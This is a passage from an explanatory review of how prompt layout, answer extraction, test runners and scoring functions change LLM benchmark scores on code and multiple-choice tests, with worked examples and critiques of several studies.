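The first two columns use the same replies, so the 16-point difference between their averages comes entirely from extraction. The third column uses new replies, and the fenced prompt could have changed the quality of the translations as well as their layout. It probably had little effect on quality, since the pattern found a match in 99% of Magicoder-S-CL's replies to both prompts and that model's accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

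Mixtral's score fell from 35.6% to 0% because it wrote a sentence such as "Here is the C++ equivalent code:" and opened its own code block instead of continuing the one the prompt had opened. The pattern captured the text between the prompt's fence and Mixtral's first fence, which contained the sentence but not the program. It matched 60% of the replies, but none of the extracted text compiled. Without Mixtral, the average for this method would be 35.1%.

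The models' ranking changed with each method. CodeLlama 13B came first when the harness ran the replies as written, last with the pattern alone, and third with the fenced prompt. It rarely used fences after the plain prompt, which helped in the first case and hurt in the second. Across the same three methods, WizardCoder Python 34B placed joint last, eighth and first. With the fenced prompt it led Magicoder-S-CL by about 21 translations out of 3,820, which is too few to show that it translates better.

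### A replication from 2026

Those models are now of historical interest, but *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer work. It tested eight open models on 12 language pairs and applied four extraction rules to the same replies. The prompt included a fenced example and ended with an opening fence.

The first rule only removes the code fences. The second also removes common introductory phrases. The third treats the reply as a continuation of the prompt's code block and keeps only what is inside that block. The fourth scores each line, adding points for signs of code, such as brackets and keywords, and subtracting points for bullets and explanatory phrases. It also repairs missing fences.

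| Model | Remove fences | Remove fences and phrases | Assume an open fence | Score each line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.4% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 27.5% |
| Mixtral | 15.6% | 21.5% | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 21.3% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3 | 11.3% | 17.4% | 0% | 17.9% |
| Phi-3 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0% | 9.8% |

Codestral came second with the simplest extraction rule but led by almost 29 points with the most flexible one. When the harness treated each reply as a continuation of the prompt's code fence, Mixtral again lost most of its score, and Llama 3 and Phi-3 scored zero.

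Kowalczuk and colleagues report that line scoring raised average accuracy by about 53% relative to the simplest rule. More than half of that gain came from Codestral. Once the harness removed both fences and introductory phrases, line scoring added at most 3 points for any model. A fairly simple rule can therefore be enough if it doesn't assume that every model follows the requested layout.

The harness also has to rename the main class in Java programs to match the file name, or the compiler would reject correct translations. A report should list edits like this, because a user would have to make them by hand.

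These eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so the study doesn't show how often current models cause such failures. Differences in processing still affect new papers. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares its own measurements with 18 published scores and finds a median difference of about two points. But Dream-7B, an open model, scored 44.5% on HumanEval, compared with a published 57.9%. On MMLU, the same model scored two points above its published result, so the new harness didn't lower scores in general. The paper attributes the HumanEval gap to how the original script generated or processed the code, but doesn't separate the two.

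### Two runners on the same programs

Two test runners can score the same extracted programs differently. Fetanat compared two runners on programs by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which made 128 attempts at each of 421 problems. These were all the HumanEval problems and 257 from MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The newer runner raised pass@1 from 31.8% to 33.7% and pass@128 from 41.6% to 44.2%.

The older runner couldn't process the tests for 11 HumanEval problems and gave every program for them a zero. The two runners' pass@128 scores on MBPP were identical, so the whole 2.6-point difference comes from HumanEval, where it equals exactly 11 problems, or 6.7 points. The older runner was also too lenient in treating a Python list and a tuple as equal, which the newer runner doesn't do.

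Fetanat recommends reporting the share of extracted programs that Python can parse, which can be measured without running tests. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 99.6%. For two versions with extra training, it fell from over 99% in an earlier run to 37% and 33%, mostly because of surplus closing brackets. The underlying cause is unknown, but it probably wasn't extraction. For the worse of the two versions, accepting a reply if any fenced block parsed gave almost the same result as taking the last block. The length limit wasn't the main cause either, since only one of that version's 36,051 invalid programs looked cut off.

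The test runner passed none of these invalid programs. Using a model as a judge avoids the work of building a test file, but a larger Qwen model that judged the replies by reading them approved 61% of the worse version's invalid programs. Its verdicts gave that version a pass@128 of 96.4%, compared with 28.3% when the test runner ran the programs.

### A missing function name

The prompt had the largest effect in Fetanat's study. MBPP's tests call a function by name, but the original prompts didn't include that name. If the tests call `count_vowels` and the model writes a correct function called `vowel_count`, the call causes an error and the program fails every test.

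When Fetanat added the expected names, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% (32 of 257 problems) to 79.38% (204 problems). The model wrote new programs for the second measurement, but chance could not produce a difference that large with 128 attempts per problem. On HumanEval, where the prompts always include the name, the same model solved about 94% of the problems at least once.

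The model can't reliably guess the name, so providing it adds information. But the name helps little in solving the problem, which the prompt already describes. The low score therefore mostly measured whether the model guessed the names used in the tests.

### Adding detail to the task

Other additions do help the model solve the problem. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied the amount of detail in HumanEval's task descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1 each problem and its reference solution and had it write a very detailed description, which another model summarised at several lengths. The function's opening line and any imports stayed the same.

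| Description | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Summary of up to 50 words | 79.9% |
| Summary of up to 100 words | 86.0% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% |
| Full detailed description | 86.0% |
| Original HumanEval prompt | 86.6% |

The model solved 28% of the problems with no description, which suggests that many function names reveal the task or that the model remembered the problems. It solved ten fewer problems with the full description than with the 200-word summary. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may cause confusion, but one program per problem is weak evidence for this.

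The score also depends on which details are missing. When given a random 80% of the paragraphs in the detailed descriptions, the model scored 74.7%, well below its score with 100-word summaries. A good summary keeps the main requirements, while random deletion can remove one that the tests check.

Extra detail helped much more on ParEval, a benchmark of scientific and parallel programming. On its OpenMP problems, which require code that runs on several processor cores at once, the same model's score rose from 66.7% with the original prompts to 96.7% with the detailed ones. This overstates what a user could gain by writing a better prompt, because the detailed descriptions drew on the reference solutions. The researchers also edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 descriptions until this same model passed at least 80% of the time.

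Showing a model its test results can raise its score. When Kowalczuk and colleagues showed Codestral its errors and let it try once more, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 70.3%. For programs that gave wrong outputs, the repair prompt included the failed tests' inputs and expected answers, and the same tests then determined the new score. Such a result shouldn't appear beside scores from a single attempt without feedback.

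### Changing only the tone

In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to change the wording of HumanEval without changing the task. A DeepSeek model rewrote each description in the style of programmers with different moods and personalities, such as a frustrated beginner or a confident senior engineer. It produced 90 versions of each problem, at three strengths of rewriting. Fourteen models then wrote 16 programs for each prompt.

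The team scored stability by comparing each problem's result with the results for its rewritten versions:

*E*(*d*) = 1 − average |*score*(original) − *score*(rewritten)|

AUC-E = [*E*(0.1) + 4*E*(0.2) + *E*(0.3)] / 9

Here *d* is the strength of the rewriting, and *score* is the share of correct programs, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. The weights in the AUC-E formula add up to only 6/9, so a perfectly stable model would get 0.667, although the paper describes AUC-E as a scale from 0 to 1.

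The reported stability scores range from about 0.40 to 0.65. If the software follows the printed formula, these correspond to average changes per problem of about 40 points at the low end and 3 points at the high end. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest pass@1, at 82.0%, but a stability score at the bottom of the range. Its overall score may have changed by much less than 40 points, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in a benchmark average.

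An average difference of 40 points is surprisingly large for a change of tone. Ma and colleagues used automatic checks to remove versions whose meaning had shifted, but some rewrites may still have lost a detail that the tests require, in which case part of the difference would come from missing information.

The paper concludes that accuracy and stability are largely separate because their correlation of −0.43 was not statistically significant. With only 14 models, the lack of significance is weak evidence for that conclusion. The 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.25, so better models could still have a strong tendency to be less stable. The measure also makes weak models look more stable, since a model that fails almost every problem has little room to change.

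### Personas, urgency and output formats

Jadhav and colleagues used 27 prompts for HumanEval+ that combined three kinds of instruction, none of which describes the programming task. A prompt could ask for the program in JSON or XML, describe the model as a developer, or stress the importance of the work. One version of the last kind mentioned a system failure and the threat of losing a job.

| Model | No added instructions | Lowest of 27 | Highest of 27 |
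|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

On average, personas made a difference of less than 1.7 points for each of the first four models. Urgent wording raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 76.6% to as much as 80.2%. XML raised it from 78.1% to 82.0%, while JSON lowered it to 75.4%.

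The paper's results show that the gains from separate instructions failed to add up when the instructions were combined. This is much less worrying than its main claim, that instructions which are harmless alone can do serious damage together. In its largest example, GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency solved 73.2% of the problems, just one problem fewer than with no added instructions. That was 12.2 points below the predicted 85.4%, which came from adding up the gains from each instruction used alone. For GPT-4o, none of the eight prompts that combined all three kinds of instruction scored below the plain prompt.

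The prediction is also very sensitive to the plain prompt's score:

predicted score = format alone + persona alone + urgency alone − 2 × plain prompt

If the plain prompt's score is 3 points too low, the prediction is 6 points too high. That score may be too low, because the plain prompt seems to have contained only the function's opening lines, with no request to complete them. With that prompt, o3-mini scored 59.8%, but it scored at least 77% with every other prompt, including those that added only a persona or a sense of urgency.

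The researchers attribute o3-mini's pattern to its hidden reasoning. It seems at least as likely that the model didn't always treat the plain prompt as a request for a complete program, or that the harness failed to find the program in its reply. Reading a few dozen of the failed replies would probably show which explanation is right. The comparison would be fairer if the researchers requested a complete Python function in every condition, so that the added instructions were the only difference.

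## One set of prompts in four layouts, across text and code

Sclar et al. changed colons, spaces and capitals inside a prompt. He et al. made a larger change, rewriting whole prompts in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON, and ran them on four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study covers all four benchmarks, which lets readers compare the effects of layout on text and on code, although its choice of scoring functions limits that comparison.

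### The same prompt in Markdown and JSON

Markdown marks headings with `#` and list items with hyphens. YAML puts each field on its own line as a name, a colon and a value, and groups fields by indentation. JSON encloses names and text values in quotation marks and groups fields with braces. Here is an invented MMLU-style prompt, first in Markdown and then in JSON.

```
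## Instructions
Answer the multiple-choice question with one letter.

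## Question
Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
- A: Oxygen
- B: Nitrogen
- C: Carbon dioxide
- D: Argon
```

```
{
  "instructions": "Answer the multiple-choice question with one letter.",
  "question": "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?",
  "options": {
    "A": "Oxygen", "B": "Nitrogen",
    "C": "Carbon dioxide", "D": "Argon"
  }
}
```

The JSON version contains the word "options", which the Markdown version lacks, because JSON needs a name for every group. Changing the layout can easily change the wording too. The sample templates in He and colleagues' paper also differ slightly in wording, so the study does not completely isolate the effect of layout. In Alzahrani and colleagues' tests, small changes of wording moved MMLU scores by little more than a point, so wording differences probably explain only a small part of the largest differences between layouts.

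Code changes more than prose does when it goes into JSON, because every line break becomes `\n`. The opening of a HumanEval problem then fits on a single line:

```
"problem": "def second_largest(numbers):\n    \"\"\"Return the second..."
```

JSON also puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside the text.

### Accuracy, pass@1 and BLEU

He and colleagues used three scoring functions for the four benchmarks.

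| Benchmark | Scoring function | What a 10-point gain means |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy | 10 more correct answers per 100 questions |
| HumanEval | pass@1 | About 16 more of the 164 problems solved |
| CodeXGLUE translation | BLEU | More text shared with the reference |
| HumanEval-X, Java to Python only | BLEU | More text shared with the reference |

CodeXGLUE has no tests, so it is usually scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer. HumanEval-X has tests, but He and colleagues used BLEU there too, so their results don't show whether any layout produced more working translations. BLEU could rank two layouts wrongly, as it sometimes does with two models.

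BLEU can also change when the translation stays the same. Suppose a model translates a function into 20 tokens that match the reference exactly, which scores 100. Given another prompt layout, it writes the same code but first adds the seven-token sentence "Here is the translated Python code:". If the harness leaves that sentence in, 20 of the 27 tokens match, along with 19 of 26 pairs, 18 of 25 triples and 17 of 24 sequences of four, and BLEU falls to 72.5. If the reply were scored by running tests instead, it would fail with the sentence left in and get full marks with it removed.

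The scales also have different baselines. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU and close to 0% on HumanEval, while copying the Java input scores 18.54 BLEU on CodeXGLUE. Layout effects of 10 points on MMLU and 10 points on CodeXGLUE are therefore not comparable in size, and their average would have no clear meaning. The study covers only one of HumanEval-X's 20 translation directions, so its results provide little evidence about layout effects when the target is a language with stricter rules, such as Go.

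### Consistency, transfer and relative spread

Two layouts can give a model the same score while changing many of its answers. If a model scores 60% on 100 questions with each of two layouts, the two sets of correct answers could be identical or could have as few as 20 questions in common. He and colleagues therefore measured consistency, the share of items on which the model gives the same answer with both layouts:

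*C*(*a*, *b*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[answerₐ(*i*) = answer_b(*i*)]

*N* is the number of items, and the bracket equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't. The measure works best with multiple choice, because two correct programs rarely have identical text.

A model that samples its replies can give different answers to the same prompt, so consistency between formats should be compared with consistency between repeated runs in one format. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) ran four open models five times on each prompt in a set of question-answering tasks. In 42.3% of cases, the five runs produced more than one answer. A consistency of 0.8 between JSON and Markdown would be little evidence that format matters if two runs with JSON also agreed on only 80% of the items.

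The second measure is transfer, which shows whether layouts that suit one model also suit another. It takes the set of best layouts for each model and divides the number of layouts in both sets by the number in either:

transfer = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If JSON and YAML work best for one model and JSON and Markdown for another, the two sets share one layout out of three in total, so transfer is 1/3. The measure is coarse with only four layouts, because two sets of two can score only 0, 1/3 or 1. Sets picked at random would average about 0.39.

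For relative spread, He and colleagues used the coefficient of mean deviation. It is the average distance of the layouts' scores from their mean, divided by that mean:

CMD = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *s̄*| / *s̄*

Here *n* is the number of layouts, *s*ᵢ is the score with layout *i* and *s̄* is the mean score. For example, in a later experiment, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, tested GPT-4o on HumanEval. The pass rates were 88.6% with the original prompts, 90.1% with JSON, 89.0% with Markdown and 87.3% with YAML. These scores differ from their mean of 88.75% by 0.15, 1.35, 0.25 and 1.45 points, an average of 0.8 points, so the CMD is 0.8/88.75, or about 0.009.

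Dividing by the mean removes the units, but a CMD of 0.05 in BLEU still describes something different from a CMD of 0.05 in accuracy, because the two scores measure different things. For the same average deviation, the CMD is also larger for weaker models. An average deviation of 4 points gives a CMD of 0.05 for a model with a mean of 80% and 0.10 for one with a mean of 40%.

### JSON on MMLU and HumanEval

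On MMLU, GPT-3.5 did best with JSON and GPT-4 did worst with it, so an evaluator who used only JSON would have found a smaller gap between the two generations than one who used any of the other three layouts. As in Sclar and colleagues' tests, a format that suits one model may not suit another. "The best layout" is therefore a poor basis for a fair comparison, because testing each model in its own best layout measures something different from testing all models in the same one.

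The paper opens with an example in which one version of GPT-3.5 answers questions on international law, and its accuracy rose by 42% when the prompt used JSON instead of Markdown. The overall MMLU results don't support an effect this large. International law is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, and examples chosen to illustrate an effect usually show a larger effect than average.

GPT-4-32k's HumanEval score fell from 76.2% with plain-text prompts to 21.95% with JSON prompts, or from 125 solved problems to 36. With JSON, the model often reasoned about the problem and then stopped before writing any code. A reply without code fails every test, even if the model could have solved the problem.

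This is still a failure, because a user who sent the same prompt would have received no program. But the model failed to finish the task in the expected form, which is almost no evidence that JSON made it worse at programming. An evaluator could separate unfinished replies from bad code by reporting how many replies contained code and what share of those passed. Asking the model to continue after its reasoning would also help.

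Thureck and colleagues found no such collapse. Their JSON prompts had the highest average pass rate of the layouts they tested. They used a newer model, GPT-4o, and also told it to output only the function and any necessary imports, which makes a reply that consists only of reasoning much less likely. The two experiments therefore can't show whether the newer model or the clearer instruction made the difference.

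### Picking the best and worst layouts afterwards

After seeing the scores, He et al. picked the best and worst layout for each model and benchmark, then tested whether the difference between them was statistically significant. This makes significant results too easy to obtain, because four layouts form six pairs and chance has probably contributed most to the pair with the widest gap.

When four layouts are equally good, a two-sided test with the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the evaluator chose which two to compare before seeing the scores. If the evaluator tests the highest score against the lowest, the rate rises to about 20%, or about 35% with a one-sided test, which checks only whether the higher score is really higher.

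Correcting for this would not remove the largest effects. A fall of 89 problems out of 164 is far too large to be due to chance, and on a test as big as MMLU even a gap of two or three points would usually remain significant. The correction matters for differences of a few problems on HumanEval, so the evidence that nearly every model is significantly sensitive to layout is weaker than the evidence for the individual large gaps.

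Thureck and colleagues used a safer procedure. They first tested whether pass rates differed anywhere among their versions of HumanEval, and compared pairs only after finding a difference. They also tightened the significance threshold to allow for the number of pairs. Another solution is to choose the best and worst layouts on one half of the items and measure the gap between them on the other half.

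The format that works best for a model can change when the test is repeated on new cases. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculations for electricity networks, presenting the problems in four formats. With 50 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with a narrative format. With 100 newly drawn cases, it did best with a procedural format, where its average error was 0.402, compared with 0.700 for the narrative one. The new cases may have been harder, or the first ranking may have been luck, and the paper says that a single run cannot distinguish these explanations. Format made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 37–38% of its answers within 5% of the correct value in all four formats.

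### The figure of 40%

The abstract of He and colleagues' paper reports that GPT-3.5's performance varied by up to 40% on a code translation task. Both translation tasks used BLEU, so this figure is a change in overlap with a reference translation. It doesn't show how many translations the change in layout broke or repaired.

The 40% figure is also relative, so its size in points depends on the starting score. If GPT-3.5's score of 69.8 BLEU on HumanEval-X were the higher of the two scores, a 40% rise to it would be about 20 points and a 40% fall from it would be about 28.

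The paper also reports a layout effect larger than 40%. GPT-4-32k's HumanEval score fell by 71% with JSON. That drop complicates the abstract's other main claim, that larger models such as GPT-4 are more robust to layout, though the claim may hold as an average over tasks.

Later papers have repeated the figure without its context. For example, *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) cites He and colleagues for "up to 40% performance variation based on prompt formatting alone", but does not mention that the figure comes from a translation task scored with BLEU.

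### Layout effects in models from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Thureck and colleagues ran the closest replication on code. They gave GPT-4o each HumanEval problem ten times in every layout, at the default temperature. The pass rates with the original, JSON, Markdown and YAML prompts differed by at most 2.8 points, or between four and five problems. Repeating each prompt reduces random variation, but the results still cover only 164 programming problems.

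The versions differ in consistency as well as punctuation. Some of the original HumanEval prompts introduce their examples with "Example:" and others with "For example:" or a misspelling of it, and the examples use many kinds of arrow. The converted prompts put every part in a fixed order under a fixed heading, and they keep the heading even when the part is empty. This more consistent structure could explain the small advantage of JSON over the original.

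Rewording the problem descriptions affected GPT-4o much more than changing only their layout, which made very little difference. The team had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite the descriptions to make them clearer, and GPT-4o's pass rate fell by almost 14 points, to 74.8%. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 18.3% of the problems, compared with 3.7% for the originals. When a model fails every attempt at a problem, the description often has a missing or altered requirement, so the Mistral model probably damaged some of the descriptions.

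McMillan's study covers more models, but on a different task. Eleven models wrote database queries after looking up the database's structure in files written in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact format designed to save tokens. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON, and the overall effect of format was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.484). Individual models' scores varied more, and the table shows some of them beside the two HumanEval results.

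| Model | Task | Best layout | Worst layout | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | HumanEval | Plain text, 76.2% | JSON, 21.95% | 54.3 | He and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | JSON, 90.1% | YAML, 87.3% | 2.8 | Thureck and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Database queries | JSON, 85% | Markdown and TOON, 83% | 1.8 | McMillan |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Database queries | YAML, 92% | Markdown, 86% | 5.4 | McMillan |
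| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Database queries | YAML, 84% | Markdown, 72% | 12.2 | McMillan |
| Qwen3-32B | Database queries | YAML, 54% | JSON, 45% | 9.8 | McMillan |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Database queries | Markdown, 71% | JSON, 51% | 20.1 | McMillan |

The three strongest models had gaps of 1.8 to 5.4 points, and the five open models had gaps of 9.8 to 20.1. McMillan takes this to mean that open models are more sensitive to format, which is probably right for Llama 4 Maverick, whose CMD is about 0.10. The smaller gaps among the open models are less convincing. If the study divided its 8,401 tests evenly, each model had only about 100 tests for each combination of format and way of supplying the files. With a different set of 100 questions for each format, a model with a true accuracy of 75% in all four would show an average gap of about 9 points by chance. Using the same questions for every format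 reduces that figure, but probably not enough to make every gap of 10 points meaningful.

Other comparisons from the same period also found no layout that was best in general. *Questionnaire meets LLM* (2025) gave GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash survey data in six formats. Different formats did best on different tasks, and plain text was competitive with HTML, JSON and XML. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) gave ten models a checklist for judging how well medical reviews report their methods. The structured formats performed comparably, and the researchers chose Markdown because people find it easier to read. That comparison used only ten reviews, so it could have missed a modest difference.

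For prompt layout, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends starting with Markdown and reports that XML also performs well. It describes JSON as well understood by the model, particularly for code, but reports that it performs "particularly poorly" for supplying a large number of documents. The guide gives no scores for these comparisons, but its distinction between a short coding prompt and a long collection of documents is sensible, and another experiment supports the idea that length matters.

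### Long prompts

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) varied both the layout and length of prompts. He tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models on facts about an invented world, so no model could know the answers from its training data. The facts appeared in Markdown, plain text, ordinary prose or tables. Up to a nominal 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98–100% of the recall questions correctly in every layout.

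At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% with plain text, 81.7% with Markdown and 86.7% with either prose or tables. Claude Sonnet 5, at 512,000 tokens, instead did best with plain text, scoring 86.7% compared with 66.7% for both Markdown and prose. In about three-quarters of its wrong answers with Markdown, Sonnet said it had insufficient information, so part of that gap reflects a greater tendency to decline. Each score comes from only 20 questions, asked three times. Haiku's 48-point gap is too large to dismiss because of the small sample, but the finer rankings are uncertain.

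MMLU and HumanEval prompts are normally far shorter than 64,000 tokens, so these gaps don't indicate how much layout affects those benchmarks. The gaps are more relevant to tests that put a whole codebase or many documents into the prompt.

Eliav also asked the models to write an essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules. Scores with Markdown and plain text usually differed by less than 2.5 points, and the layout that scored higher often changed as the number of rules grew. The main exception came with 40 rules, when the share of rules that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed was 18.1 points lower in prose than in plain text. Many of the affected replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what seemed to be the model's own checking of the rules. This resembles GPT-4-32k's failure on HumanEval and shows that a layout can still greatly lower a recent model's score by leading it to leave out the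 answer.

### The layout of the prompt and the format of the reply

A prompt template can be written in JSON, ask for a reply in JSON, or do both. Asking for a JSON reply can have much larger effects than writing the prompt in JSON, because it changes the text that the extraction rule has to process. *Format Matters* (2026) asked 13 open models to pick out names and other details from text and return them as JSON, XML or plain label-value pairs. Replies were scored with F1, which combines the share of the details a model finds with the share of its findings that are right. The choice of format changed F1 by between 2 and 46 points, depending on the model and dataset.

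Mehta also varied the reply format, using five templates on seven question-answering tasks. The average gap between the best and worst template was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4. When the template asked for JSON without Markdown, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence. The harness could parse only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. Gaps this large reflect whether the harness can parse a model's replies more than how well the model reads a question in a given layout.

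## Deciding whether a swing comes from the model or the scorer

A change of layout can lower a score either because the model gives worse answers or because the scorer fails to recognise good ones. Suppose a model replies "B" to one version of the question about the seasons and "The tilt of its axis" to another. A scoring rule that accepts only a letter marks the second reply wrong, although both replies give the same answer. If the second reply is "C", the model has given a different answer, and changing the extraction rule will not fix that.

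Some failures fit neither description, such as when GPT-4-32k replied to JSON prompts without writing any code. Evaluators should count missing answers separately, because their importance depends on the purpose of the test. A company that feeds replies straight into other software needs the right format as well as the right answer, while a researcher measuring knowledge needs only the right answer.

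### What happens when a judge replaces the rules

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. They tested four open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of their six datasets were multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA-Diamond. The other three required written answers: MATH, NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. They did not use MMLU or HumanEval.

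Each dataset had 12 prompt templates. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels and how they asked for the answer. The team first scored the results with conventional rules. For multiple choice, they compared the probabilities of the options. For NarrativeQA, they measured word overlap with the reference, and for MATH they used software that recognises equivalent expressions. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each written reply against the reference answer, as in answer matching.

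The difference was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The true range was probably 1.7.)

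The models' ranking also varied less between templates. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Dataset | Models compared | Rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
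| SimpleQA | 7 | – | 0.81 |

(For NarrativeQA with rules, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.)

The judge had the same effect on an older model, so the use of newer models doesn't explain it. Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

This is strong evidence against scoring by option probabilities at the start of a reply, but it doesn't show that evaluators need a judge. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask the model to put a phrase before its choice, such as "I have chosen option". A harness that compares option probabilities at the start of such a reply is probably checking the wrong position, as in the test where a model scored 21.1% on MMLU. Gemma-2's lowest score, 25%, is what guessing would produce. The judge read complete replies, but a simple rule for finding the letter in them might have worked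 just as well.

Hua and colleagues' results on MATH support this, since well-made rules were about as steady as the judge, with rank correlations of 0.959 and 0.965. *The Format Tax* (2026), which compares free-form replies with structured ones, also reports that a fixed rule for extracting answer letters was reliable in every format on its multiple-choice tests.

The judge also didn't remove all the variation. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that templates matter little, but the other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA-Diamond, 48% did. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Average accuracy stayed steady because the gains and losses largely cancelled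 out.

### Evidence that the answers themselves change

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a prompt without changing its meaning accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open Llama and Qwen models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and ran two of the open models on HumanEval and a mathematics test. Their changes included typos, missing minor words, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, personas and paraphrases. To check that the questions were still answerable, they had GPT-5 review 2,400 altered questions, and it flagged five as missing essential information.

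Their calculation gives each answer a value *Y* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then splits the variance into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = variance between items + average variance within an item

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when a model answers the same question correctly with some prompts and incorrectly with others. The second part made up about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. On MMLU, it was over half.

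This share can be high even when the score is the same with every prompt. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 20 right with half of the prompts. The total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variance within items is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so prompts account for 56% of the variance. Yet the model could score exactly 90% with every prompt. The share tends to be high on saturated benchmarks, where few questions are consistently hard. Romanou and colleagues give this as the likely reason for MMLU's result. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe the share as an upper bound that may include random variation.

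They also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Many of these reorderings were small. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of six lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Without few-shot examples, the average correlation was 0.91 with extra spaces around punctuation, 0.82 with typos, and 0.63 with line breaks around the prompt.

Some of the largest losses probably come from scoring. For multiple-choice questions, the harness accepted an answer only inside answer tags. When the team put quotation marks around the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% without examples and from 33.1% to 10.7% with them. Guessing would score about 25% on most of these tests, so at 10.7%, more than half of the replies probably contained no answer that the harness could read.

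The HumanEval results have a similar problem. Changes to individual words lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied broken words into its code, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. A variable name no longer works once it is split, unlike a word in an English question, which usually keeps its meaning. The starting score of 37.2% is also suspiciously low, since the smaller Qwen3-14B scored 87.8% on HumanEval in *Inference for Reasoning Models*.

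A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 is more convincing because it left out questions whose answers the harness couldn't extract. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% when the model answered directly, and from 93.0% to 90.6% when it reasoned first. These losses came from the model choosing more wrong answers, not from the scorer missing badly formatted ones. The effect was only two to three points, even though the default setting gave every word a 50% chance of a typo.

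Romanou and colleagues' results for paraphrases are close to those of Hua and colleagues. With no examples in the prompt, the worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points on average and the open models' scores by at most 1.2, but GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. So for most of these models, rewording an intact question affects average accuracy only slightly, and less than damaging its text does.

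Individual answers are less stable than average scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of questions when the wording changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore counts how often a paraphrase turns a right answer wrong and how often it does the reverse. Evaluators need both counts to distinguish a model whose answers stay the same from one whose changes cancel out in the average score.

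### How much a judge's verdict depends on its instructions

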